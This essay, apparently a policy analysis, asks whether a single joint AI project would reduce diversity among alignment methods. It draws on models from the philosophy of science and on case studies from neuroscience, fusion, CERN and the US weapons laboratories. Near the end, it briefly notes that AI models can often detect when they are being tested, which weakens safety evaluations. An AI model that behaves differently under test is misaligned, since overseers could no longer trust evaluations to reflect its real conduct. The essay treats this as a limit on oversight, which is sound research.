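Scherer notes that the most profitable tenth of innovations in commercial research earn between 48% and 93% of the profits, which is a strong reason to keep trying for a better innovation. That reason is weaker for alignment, since a method can't be more than completely reliable.

Combining approaches makes a bigger difference. If a developer can build all five into one system, and any one of them is enough to keep it safe, the system is safe 83% of the time without anyone having to pick the right method. Shared failures still matter just as much. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times, but if they are perfectly correlated, this happens once in ten. The methods that combine easily with today's models also tend to share weaknesses, though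 techniques that alter a model's internal activity are a partial exception. Scientist AI might not combine with the others because it would need a different design and training, in which case a project would still have to choose between it and the usual approach.

The weakest-link figures depend on how bad a failure would be. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, distinguishes recoverable disasters, such as wars and recessions, from extinction, which leaves nobody to repair the damage. If only one failure in ten is irrecoverable, a single deployer causes an irrecoverable catastrophe 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1), and at least one of five independent deployers does so 30% of the time (1 − 0.93^5).

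When most failures are recoverable, people can abandon a bad system and switch to a competitor's. Five deployers are still much more dangerous than one, but they give the world a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and having at least one working method, compared with 30% for a single deployer with a single method. Whether five deployers are better than one then depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than having no working method. A joint project that tried all five approaches and could tell which worked would still do better than either.

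*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can still produce harmful results as a group. If so, even the 0.2% is too optimistic. Having a single developer wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it might deploy millions of interacting copies of a system.

Finally, Scherer finds that the case for running projects in parallel is stronger when they exchange ideas. But teams that learn from each other may also pick up the same mistaken assumption. Suppose sharing raises each approach's overall chance of working from 30% to 40%, but introduces a 50% chance that they all fail together. The chance that at least one of five works then falls from 83% to 50%. In this example, sharing lowers the chance of success once the chance of a shared failure exceeds about 13%. Teams could reduce this risk by sharing their tests and the faults they find, but developing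 their methods separately.

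## Why might one institution settle on one method?

The director of a joint project would have the money and authority to try several approaches and deploy one that works. But a number of pressures would push the director towards a single approach, and some of them grow with the size of the project.

### Five pressures on a director

The most basic reason is that a frontier training run takes too much computing power to duplicate easily. A project that puts most of its chips into one enormous run to stay ahead of outsiders can't do a second run of that size at the same time. This hardly matters for methods that shape a model after pretraining, because several teams can each take a copy of the same base model. It matters much more for methods like Bengio's Scientist AI, which might need different training from the start. The project is therefore least able to try the methods that differ most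 from the others, and those would help most if the usual methods share a flaw.

A single project would also have one budget committee setting its priorities. Suppose the committee ranks proposals every year and funds them in order until the money runs out. Each decision may be sensible, but the same people make all of them. If they believe that models will keep writing out their reasoning, proposals that depend on this will rank highest every year. If five companies each had their own committee, one of them might disagree.

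The same few leaders would control promotions and access to chips, so researchers' careers would depend on them. A young researcher who thinks an unpopular method has a one-in-ten chance of working would be unwise to spend five years on it, even if the project would benefit from somebody doing so. If the project were exclusive, the researcher also could not take the method to a competitor, because there would be none.

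Governments also have to agree on a plan before they pay for it. After years of negotiation, they will be reluctant to start again just because one team has had a surprising result. In Intelsat for AGI, even changing the alignment targets would take a two-thirds vote. Governments like their money to be spent at home, which spreads the work across countries, but each country usually builds a different part of the same design rather than trying a different method.

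Finally, secrecy keeps critics out. The rules that protect a dangerous model from thieves may also hide the experiments in which the alignment method failed. Then only employees would know about those experiments, and their careers depend on the leaders who chose the method.

A determined director could resist the pressure to settle on one method, and the project's founders could write rules to protect rival teams. Philosophers of science have worked out what such a director should aim for and how a group of scientists can manage without a director.

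### The philosopher-monarch

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who controls all the scientists and judges the merits of every theory perfectly. In his main example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray pictures of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance. The chemists are all rational, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only the toy models would have worked.

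The monarch would have divided them. Suppose a method with n chemists succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work. If there are N chemists, and p₁ and p₂ are the values of p for X-rays and toy models, the monarch does best by giving X-rays

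n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

chemists. Some chemists should build models whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, with k = 0.05, p₁ = 60% and p₂ = 30%. If everyone uses X-rays, the group succeeds about 60% of the time. The monarch would assign 57 chemists to X-rays and 43 to models, which raises the figure to 83%. The monarch's judgement doesn't need to be very good. A monarch who thought models had only a 3% chance would still assign 20 chemists to them, and the group would succeed 78% of the time.

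Kitcher's more surprising result is that selfish chemists can do nearly as well with nobody in charge. If they care only about winning a prize, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to get it, then users of a popular method face more competition, so some chemists switch to the less promising one. With the same numbers, they stop switching when 72 are using X-rays and 28 are building models, and the group succeeds 81% of the time. Somewhat too many still use the more promising method, which is the mistake Dasgupta and Maskin expect of competing teams.

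This incentive would be weaker inside a single institution. The reward there is mostly promotion, and leaders who favor X-ray work may not give a model-builder much credit until someone finds the structure. In alignment, there may never be a clear point at which someone has found the answer.

The incentive also fails when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose model-building gains almost nothing from its first few chemists and reaches its full potential with 30. If all 100 chemists are using X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to model-building alone has a chance of about 0.1%, so nobody switches. If 30 switch together, each has a 1% chance. Kitcher concludes that science benefits from laboratory directors who can move all their staff to another method when they change their own minds.

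In frontier AI, the critical mass includes chips as well as people. The nearest thing to Kitcher's laboratory director is the head of a company with its own data centres, and a merger would remove that position or place its holder under somebody else. The idea of a monarch still supports the joint project, though. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division of scientists depends on institutions as well as an invisible hand. A director with the monarch's powers could do better than the market, provided the pressures described above didn't stop them from using those powers.

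### When everybody sees the same bad result

A group that starts out divided may agree too soon. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers deciding whether to try a new treatment. They put the probability that it is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two who think it is probably better try it, and the other two stay with the old treatment, whose success rate everyone already knows.

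The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it are unlucky and get results that count slightly against it. The chance of this is 16%. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody tries it again, so they never find out that the results were a fluke. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her confidence would have stayed above 0.5 and she would have run another experiment.

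A single director might have done even worse. The four starting beliefs average just under 0.5, so a director who held that average belief and chose one treatment for everybody would never have tried the new treatment.

Zollman's full model, which he adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process many times by computer. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each scientist starts with a random belief about which is better and tries the treatment they favour on 1,000 patients. The scientists then look at their own results and their neighbours', update their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence), and choose again. A run ends when everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

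If ten scientists all see one another's results, they settle on the better treatment about 89% of the time. If they stand in a circle and each sees only the results of the two beside them, they do so about 97% of the time. Misleading results spread less far in the circle, so somebody is usually still testing the new treatment when better evidence arrives. But good results also spread slowly, so the circle takes much longer to agree.

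In a second version, published in 2010, Zollman found that stubbornness also helps. Scientists who start with strong opinions keep testing a treatment after a few bad results. But if they are both stubborn and isolated, they may never agree. The group needs what he calls transient diversity, in which its members disagree long enough to test each option properly and then converge.

Zollman's historical example is less convincing. Doctors once debated whether bacteria or stomach acid caused ulcers. He blamed an influential 1954 study for persuading them to drop the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right. But a later analysis of the medical literature suggests that researchers had largely abandoned that explanation before 1954.

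Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with a much wider range of parameter values and found that the circle's advantage is often tiny or absent. With ten scientists, the advantage falls below two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. It also shrinks as the group grows. A fully connected group of 100 finds the better treatment 99.1% of the time and takes 20 rounds on average, while a circle of 100 always finds it but takes 1,977 rounds.

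So isolation helps only when learning is hard, either because the options are nearly equal, because there are few researchers, or because each round yields little data. Alignment at the frontier could well meet these conditions. There are only a handful of developers, each can afford few large training runs, and current tests often miss the faults that distinguish a bad method from a good one. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that the models are too simple for anyone to say with confidence which real communities they describe.

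They also think there are better remedies than withholding results from scientists. Researchers could insist on more evidence before dropping an option, or some could keep exploring options that look worse. A joint project could therefore share every result and still keep several methods going. But it would have to let separate teams decide for themselves when to give up, which a director with one budget may find hard to accept.

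### The Human Brain Project

Europe has already tried something like this in neuroscience. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, each expected to cost about €1 billion over ten years. The Commission planned to pay roughly half, and national governments and other sources would pay the rest. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, led the project and planned to combine what was known about neurons and their connections into a computer simulation of the whole human brain.

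Many neuroscientists thought this was premature, because nobody knew enough about how neurons connect or how their activity produces thought. Some laboratories refused to join. In June 2014 the project's leaders submitted a plan for the next phase that narrowed the work further by removing a subproject on cognitive neuroscience (the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language) and its 18 laboratories. The leaders argued that the project existed mainly to build computing tools, and that the excluded groups could take part through nationally funded partner projects.

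The following month, more than 150 scientists published an open letter to the Commission, which about 800 eventually signed. They objected to the project's "overly narrow approach" and to how its leaders ran it, and asked for an independent review. They said they would boycott the partner projects unless the project was reformed. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to spend the money on a wider range of neuroscience.

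The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the German research centre at Jülich. His report, published in March 2015, supported the critics on most points. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations and that too much power lay with one man, Markram, who sat on every decision-making body and on the advisory boards meant to assess his work. The report recommended that the project concentrate on tools other scientists could use, bring cognitive neuroscience back and change how it was governed.

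The board dissolved the three-person executive committee that had run the project, which included Markram. New groups working on cognition joined through an open competition, and Katrin Amunts, who maps the brain at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, new kinds of brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors were testing to guide epilepsy surgery. It never simulated a whole human brain. Some neuroscientists also complained that the broader project had become a collection of loosely connected studies.

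Four of the five pressures are easy to recognise here. The same leaders set the priorities, controlled the budget and sat on the boards that should have challenged them, and the whole project had committed itself to a single ambitious plan. The exception was secrecy, because the critics could read the plan. Most of them also had jobs and grants that Markram didn't control, and within about eight months they got a report that changed the project. In an exclusive AI project, people with the same objections would probably be employees bound by secrecy agreements, or outsiders who had never seen the plan.

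But the story doesn't show that central funding always reduces variety. A whole-brain simulation was an unusual bet that ordinary grant committees would have been unlikely to fund on this scale. The Commission added it to a field that already had many other funders, and the trouble started when one group of leaders decided what else the project should contain. We also don't know whether the original plan would have failed, because the reforms changed its goals before it could be tested.

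### Fusion and the tokamak

Fusion research already has a joint project, ITER, an experimental reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States agreed in 2006 to build in France. It is a tokamak, which confines extremely hot gas in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field, partly by driving an electric current through the gas. The members build different components, but they all work to the same design.

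ITER's members originally hoped to produce its first plasma in 2016. In 2024 they postponed the start of research to 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel to 2039. If every fusion researcher had had to wait for ITER, the field would have lost decades.

The main alternative to the tokamak, the stellarator, shapes the magnetic field with twisted coils. The coils make it much harder to build, but it is easier to run continuously because it doesn't need a large current in the gas. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a large stellarator, began operating in 2015, well after Germany had joined ITER through the EU. Japan had run one since 1998. In the United States, a laboratory that studies nuclear weapons used lasers to compress a fuel pellet, and in December 2022 it got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had delivered to it. By 2025, more than 50 private companies were working on fusion,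 many with designs other than the tokamak.

ITER competed with other research for money. The US government proposed closing a smaller tokamak at MIT while its payments to ITER were rising, and the machine shut down in 2016. But alternative approaches to fusion survived because ITER's members never agreed to stop other research and had their own reasons to continue it.

Most of the convergence on tokamaks also came before ITER. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported tokamak results far better than anyone else's, and a British team confirmed them the next year. Laboratories around the world then switched to tokamaks, and Princeton converted its stellarator into one. In 1986 the US government mothballed a $372 million machine of another type before it had run any experiments. Laboratories in countries that were Cold War rivals had copied the leader without a joint project requiring it.

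### Superalignment

A company that builds frontier AI can also drop an alignment project, as OpenAI did in 2024. In July 2023 it had set up a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team aimed within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

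In an early experiment, the team used a weak model to supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. They trained GPT-4 on answers, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older than GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its full ability. The result suggested that the problem was real and that researchers could study it before superhuman AI existed.

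Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never received the promised fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company.

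Before the end of the month, Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same line of research, including the plan to automate it. If OpenAI had been the only frontier developer, he could have gone to a university, but not to another place with frontier models and the chips to experiment on them. His method might still have survived in whatever form OpenAI's managers chose. OpenAI's decision set the field back less than it might have because he could continue without the company's agreement.

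### Interpretability at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team made a more deliberate change. For years its main goal was to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had moved towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

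His reasons are good. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, so monitors need to look inside models. Investigators of incidents such as the one in AISI's testing also want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Completely explaining a model's internal activity has proved difficult, but Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate that activity into text. The team still does some basic science.

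If Anthropic were the only developer, this reasonable decision would have ended most of the effort to explain the newest models completely. Having other developers protects against this less than one might hope, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains. In his talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, team leader Neel Nanda lists Anthropic's work among the studies that influenced him. Two of the three leading developers have therefore moved in the same direction within about a year, and they didn't do so independently.

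Researchers at Goodfire, a much smaller company, still pursue the older ambition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying neurons directly because they misread their early evidence. They had thought that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, which would make most neurons impossible to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

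He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also a long way from knowing whether the whole network would deceive its users. But if he is right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned away from trying to explain networks completely just as it was becoming easier. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So a method can find a new backer after two leading developers have given it less priority. Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from models that anyone can download, so even with an exclusive project, outside researchers might still be able to do this kind of work, though not on the project's newest models.

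### Competitors copy one another too

Competing companies can still settle on the same alignment method. AI companies sell similar products to much the same customers. Those customers will pay for a model that writes good code and refuses fewer harmless requests, but they can't easily tell whether it would remain safe if it became far more capable. A company that spends heavily on a slow method has to explain the cost to its investors. When one company's approach seems to work, the others can copy it by reading its papers and hiring its researchers.

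A public project would have more freedom to be patient. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) review ways a scientific community might keep several approaches alive. They reject many as impractical or unethical, such as encouraging scientists to distrust each other in order to prolong disagreement. But they consider it promising for funding bodies to coordinate what scientists work on. A public funder can pay for exploration that each scientist would rather leave to others.

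Wu and O'Connor also recommend requiring companies to share their research. In one model they describe, a small group that keeps its results secret, as companies often do, tends to reach the truth more often than everyone else. The others have less evidence and spend longer trying poor options, and the secretive group learns from their efforts. Secrecy between companies can therefore prolong variety, but it benefits the secretive companies.

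An additional project with public money could specialise in methods that companies neglect. An exclusive project could fund them too, but it would also be responsible for building the most capable system in the world, probably by one of the usual methods. If its director gave chips to an unusual approach, the project would have fewer to use for making that system safer or more capable.

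## Have other joint programmes kept rival teams alive?

Some large institutions have paid for rival teams for decades. CERN has two big experiments that look for the same particles, mainly so that each can check the other. The US government has two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, and the second has sometimes pursued ideas that the first had passed over. The weapons programme belongs to one country, so it is not a joint project, but its funders also had to decide whether to keep paying for two teams.

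### ATLAS and CMS

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, smashes protons together. Any new particle this produces usually decays almost at once, so physicists have to identify it from its debris. Two detectors on opposite sides of the ring, ATLAS and CMS, record that debris.

ATLAS and CMS share the accelerator, its beams and some of the software that simulates collisions, but their detectors are quite different. CMS bends the paths of charged particles with one very strong magnet, while ATLAS has a weaker magnet at its centre and huge coils around the outside. CMS measures the energy of photons (particles of light) with crystals, and ATLAS uses lead and liquid argon. A fault in one design is therefore unlikely to appear in the other.

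The ATLAS and CMS detectors at CERN each have their own collaboration of about 3,000 scientists, who elect their own leader and analyse their own data. CERN paid at most about a fifth of the cost of building either detector. Most of the rest came from research agencies and universities in dozens of countries, which also employ most of the scientists. Because most of ATLAS's budget isn't CERN's money, CERN's management couldn't close ATLAS by giving that budget to CMS.

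CERN chose between designs for the LHC's general-purpose detectors at the start, but it kept two. Four groups submitted proposals in 1992. Two of them merged to form ATLAS, and the next year a scientific committee preferred ATLAS and CMS to the remaining group.

In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964 as part of an explanation of why other particles have mass. CMS's paper, *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012), gives its mass as 125.3 GeV, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.5. (A proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) ATLAS's *Observation of a new particle* (2012) gives 126.0 GeV, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 0.4 each. The two figures agree within their uncertainties.

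The signal had a significance of 5.0 standard deviations in CMS and 5.9 in ATLAS. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at 5 or above, a level that chance alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. Either team could therefore have claimed the discovery alone, but the two results together made it very unlikely that a faulty detector or a mistake in one team's analysis was responsible.

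### A signal that both teams saw

In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV. The excess might have come from a new particle, six times as heavy as the Higgs boson, that no accepted theory predicted. *Model-independent combination of diphoton constraints at 750 GeV* (2015) gives the significance as 3.6 standard deviations in ATLAS and 2.6 in CMS. According to *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), the teams' best estimates of the mass were also close, at 750 GeV and 760 GeV, and adding older data raised the significance in CMS to 3.4 standard deviations. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what the particle could be.

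Those significances are "local", meaning they give the odds of a fluke at one particular mass. The teams had searched a wide range of masses, and a fluke somewhere in that range is much more likely. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), ATLAS reported a local significance of up to 3.9, or odds of about 1 in 20,000. After allowing for the whole search, this fell to 2.1, or about 1 in 56. The teams run a great many searches, so they should expect some results like that. Much of the excitement came from two detectors finding something at about the same mass.

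The excess both teams had seen in their 2015 data was a fluke. By August 2016 each had analysed nearly four times as much new data. ATLAS found no significant excess at that mass in the new data (*Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector*, 2016), and CMS found none near 750 GeV (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016).

Neither team had claimed a discovery, so the agreed threshold worked as intended. But two teams with different equipment, leaders and analyses had still found signs of the same nonexistent particle. Separate detectors protect against a fault in one of them, but not against coinciding flukes in both. Physicists settled the matter within eight months because they could collide more protons.

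### The mass of the W boson

Sometimes another institution has to do the check. The W boson is a particle involved in some kinds of radioactive decay, and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, predicts its mass very precisely. In 2022 the CDF collaboration at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, published the most precise measurement of that mass so far, which was about seven standard deviations above the prediction.

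| Source | Mass of the W boson (MeV) | Uncertainty (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 | 6 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CDF's physicists added a random number to their result and removed it only after finishing the analysis, so that they couldn't steer towards the answer they expected. Fermilab also had a rival team, DZero, which had measured 80,375 MeV. But DZero's uncertainty of 23 MeV was too large to settle the question, and neither team could collect more data because Fermilab had shut down their accelerator in 2011.

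ATLAS then reanalysed old data and got a result close to the prediction. The CMS result, in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), carries more weight because it is almost as precise as CDF's. The two differ by 73 MeV, more than five times their combined uncertainty if their errors are independent. This suggests that CDF made a mistake, but not what the mistake was. If Fermilab had been the only institution allowed to do this kind of physics, CDF's figure would probably still be the best available.

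### Why America founded a second weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller wanted the United States to build a hydrogen bomb, and he thought Los Alamos was doing too little about it. A second laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's job was to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. This was meant to reduce the risk that a single group of designers would share the same blind spots.

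*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes a less orderly founding. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, gave in to pressure from Teller and the Air Force. It chose Livermore largely because it already had a site there from a failing accelerator project, and because some talented young physicists were nearby in Berkeley. An early plan called for 81 people, who would mainly help Los Alamos with measurements. The laboratory had no precisely defined mission when it opened, so its founders don't seem to have had a detailed plan for a rivalry.

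Livermore's early tests went badly. Its first nuclear test, Ruth, in March 1953, left more than half of its 300-foot steel tower standing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's official history. The next test, Ray, also failed. In 1954 the laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test produced 100 kilotons instead of the expected megaton. Scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful about the 1953 failures, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), a history that Los Alamos itself published.

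Yet Livermore kept growing. Hacker reports that before its results improved, it already had more than a thousand staff, and its annual budget had doubled to $14 million. A committee that ranked the two laboratories by recent results would probably have closed Livermore.

### How the laboratories competed

The two laboratories shared a government funder and a test site in Nevada, and for decades the University of California managed both. But they had separate directors, designers and methods, and each worked with its own branch of Sandia, a laboratory that makes the non-nuclear parts of weapons. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* attributes their different strategies partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work and to congressional support for competition.

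The armed forces said what kind of weapon they wanted, and the laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The government chose the winners, but nuclear tests showed whether the designs worked. The United States carried out 1,032 tests between 1945 and 1992.

Livermore's best-known success was the warhead for Polaris, a missile that submarines could launch from underwater. At a Navy study in 1956, Teller promised a one-megaton warhead, far smaller than any existing one, within five years. By his account, everyone else there, including the Los Alamos representatives, thought this impossible in the near future. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* says Los Alamos took only a token part in the study that followed, and Livermore got the job. The first submarine with a full load of Polaris missiles went to sea in November 1960. If Los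 Alamos had been the only laboratory, the Navy might have waited years longer for such a warhead.

But the warhead, called the W47, could have produced a small nuclear explosion if an accident had set off its chemical explosive at a single point. The United States had suspended nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, so Livermore couldn't develop a safer design and added a mechanical safety device instead. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) explains that the device corroded and often failed to release. A large fraction of the warheads would have been duds, and the number was rising as they aged. Livermore eventually replaced the part of the warhead that had made the device necessary.

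Both laboratories also underestimated how sensitive some of their designs were to radioactive ageing, even though they prided themselves on thinking differently. Miller and colleagues list six such designs from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. Nuclear testing exposed the mistake when Livermore's W45 and Los Alamos's B43, each in an aged condition, gave only half their expected yield.

Miller and colleagues worked at Livermore and argued for continued nuclear testing, so they had reason to stress problems that only tests could find. Ray Kidder, a colleague who studied the same question for Congress, was much more confident that the government could keep existing weapons reliable with little or no testing. But Miller and colleagues gave specific examples. About a third of the designs that entered service after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of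 those cases testing had also revealed the problem.

### Rivals as reviewers

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore reviewed each other's work only occasionally. In the best-known case, Livermore was developing a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. According to the National Academies, Los Alamos showed that it wouldn't work. Livermore had a strong interest in the idea, and few people outside the two laboratories could have judged it.

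Rival teams can also misjudge each other's work. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists concluded that the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, was unsafe and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reports that they were mistaken.

Reviews became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Each laboratory now simulates warheads with its own computer programs. According to Bartman, both use Sierra, a supercomputer at Livermore that they share equally with Sandia, but deliberately keep their programs separate. The laboratories have more confidence in results that are similar across different programs. When the results differ, they look for the reason, and this has helped them understand how plutonium behaves.

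Since about 2008, a team from each laboratory has also assessed the other's warheads every year, using its own methods. Each team reports privately to the director of the laboratory it reviews, and no funding depends on the result. The National Academies consider these reviews very beneficial, partly because neither side wins or loses.

The review contrasts it with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a government design contest in the 2000s. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting with officials from the departments that would choose the winner. The criticism improved both designs but caused resentment that remained in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The review recommends letting rivals criticise each other's work and respond to the criticism before outsiders see the results.

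### Was the second laboratory worth it?

Washington Monthly reports that historians think the rancour was probably worthwhile because competition gave the United States the hydrogen bomb sooner. The dates make that hard to believe. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the crucial idea in March 1951, and Los Alamos tested it successfully in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened and before Livermore had tested anything. The prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos, but Livermore itself contributed little.

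The evidence for later gains is better. The National Academies credit the competition with much smaller warheads and, later in the Cold War, with safety improvements such as explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident. They accept that keeping independent teams costs more, but judge that the benefits probably outweigh the cost. They also found few cases where peer review had led to a major change of course, and no clear case where it had missed a problem. Without nuclear tests, though, a missed problem might not come to light.

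These benefits to the American weapons programme weren't necessarily good for the world. Between 1958 and 1987 the two laboratories put 41 new designs into service. Their competition for orders may have encouraged the government to buy more kinds of weapon than it needed. For much of the Cold War, the armed forces wanted small warheads with large yields, so the laboratories competed to make them.

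### What kept the rivals going

In both cases, a team could survive setbacks because no rival or single manager controlled all its support. ATLAS and CMS each have dozens of funders. Livermore depended on one government, but it had supporters in Congress, the armed forces and the agency that funded it. Separate leaders also let each team keep working on a design that the other thought hopeless.

The teams had enough in common to understand each other, though they still differed enough to disagree. Sandia, by contrast, had no real equivalent, so it had fewer outside experts to call on. Its own reviewers missed a mathematical error in a safety system, and a British reviewer later noticed it.

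Each pair of rivals also accepted a test that neither could manipulate, so the loser could hardly dispute the result. In physics the test was the threshold of five standard deviations, together with the chance to collect more data, and in weapons design it was a nuclear explosion.

The National Academies add another condition, a strong sense of threat from abroad. CERN has kept rival teams for decades without one, so it probably isn't essential. A programme without such a threat may need some other reason to tolerate the expense of rival teams. CERN's reason is that few physicists would believe a major discovery that only one team could check.

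Rival teams can also lose their independence over time. By 2015 many staff were moving between Los Alamos and Livermore, and officials were encouraging the laboratories to share programs and ways of working. Some observers worried that the two laboratories were becoming too alike to check each other properly.

All of this evidence comes from a few programmes whose rival teams survived. Other programmes may have met the same conditions and still merged their teams, so the conditions seem to help but may not be enough to keep rival teams separate.

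### Where the comparison with AI fails

The same beams pass through both ATLAS and CMS, and a collision in one detector takes almost nothing away from the other. But a chip can't train two teams' AI models at the same time. Sierra is a closer comparison because its users have to divide its time, but they use it to check weapons that mostly already exist rather than racing to build the most powerful one.

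Mistakes in alignment research also have very different consequences from mistakes at CERN, where detectors produce measurements of nature rather than systems that people deploy. The false 750 GeV signal wasted some months of theorists' work. But if two alignment teams both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, people might give it important work before anyone collected more data.

Warheads are closer to AI in this respect, because the government did deploy them. Having two laboratories provided some insurance against duds, since another design could often replace one that failed. Accidental explosions were a weakest-link problem, because one unsafe design could cause a disaster however safe the others were. Miller and colleagues list seven designs, from both laboratories, that raised concerns about accidental nuclear explosions after entering service. A second laboratory made it more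 likely that somebody would find a safer design, but each extra design in service added to the risk of an accident.

The biggest difference is that weapons designers could run a full test. Los Alamos tested its W80 warhead extensively without a nuclear explosion, even at the lowest temperature it was supposed to withstand, and found no sign of trouble. When the lab exploded a cold one underground, the first stage gave only a small fraction of its expected yield. The designers could then change the design and test it again. Alignment researchers have only the equivalent of the non-nuclear tests. They can check a model's behaviour in simulations and look inside it, but they can't safely release a system far more capable than people to find out what it would do.

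The weapons laboratories have been in a somewhat similar position since 1992, because they can no longer explode their warheads. But they can check their computer programs against records of more than a thousand explosions, and a warhead doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. Alignment teams have no such records for systems more capable than today's, and the models they study can often detect when they are being tested. Agreement between two teams that a model was safe would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore, especially if both teams had relied on the same kind of test.

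## How could a joint AI project keep rival alignment teams?

A joint project could fund rival teams within one institution, each pursuing a competing approach with its own leader and budget. The teams would have to share some things, or there would be little point in a single project. But a flaw in anything they share could affect all of them at once. Four existing ideas for doing this differ mainly in what the teams would share.

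### A portfolio of programmes

After proposing a European laboratory, the Centre for Future Generations published a blueprint for it, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025). The blueprint borrows its plan for organising research from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Agencies of this kind recruit people with ambitious ideas as programme directors and let them decide whom to fund.

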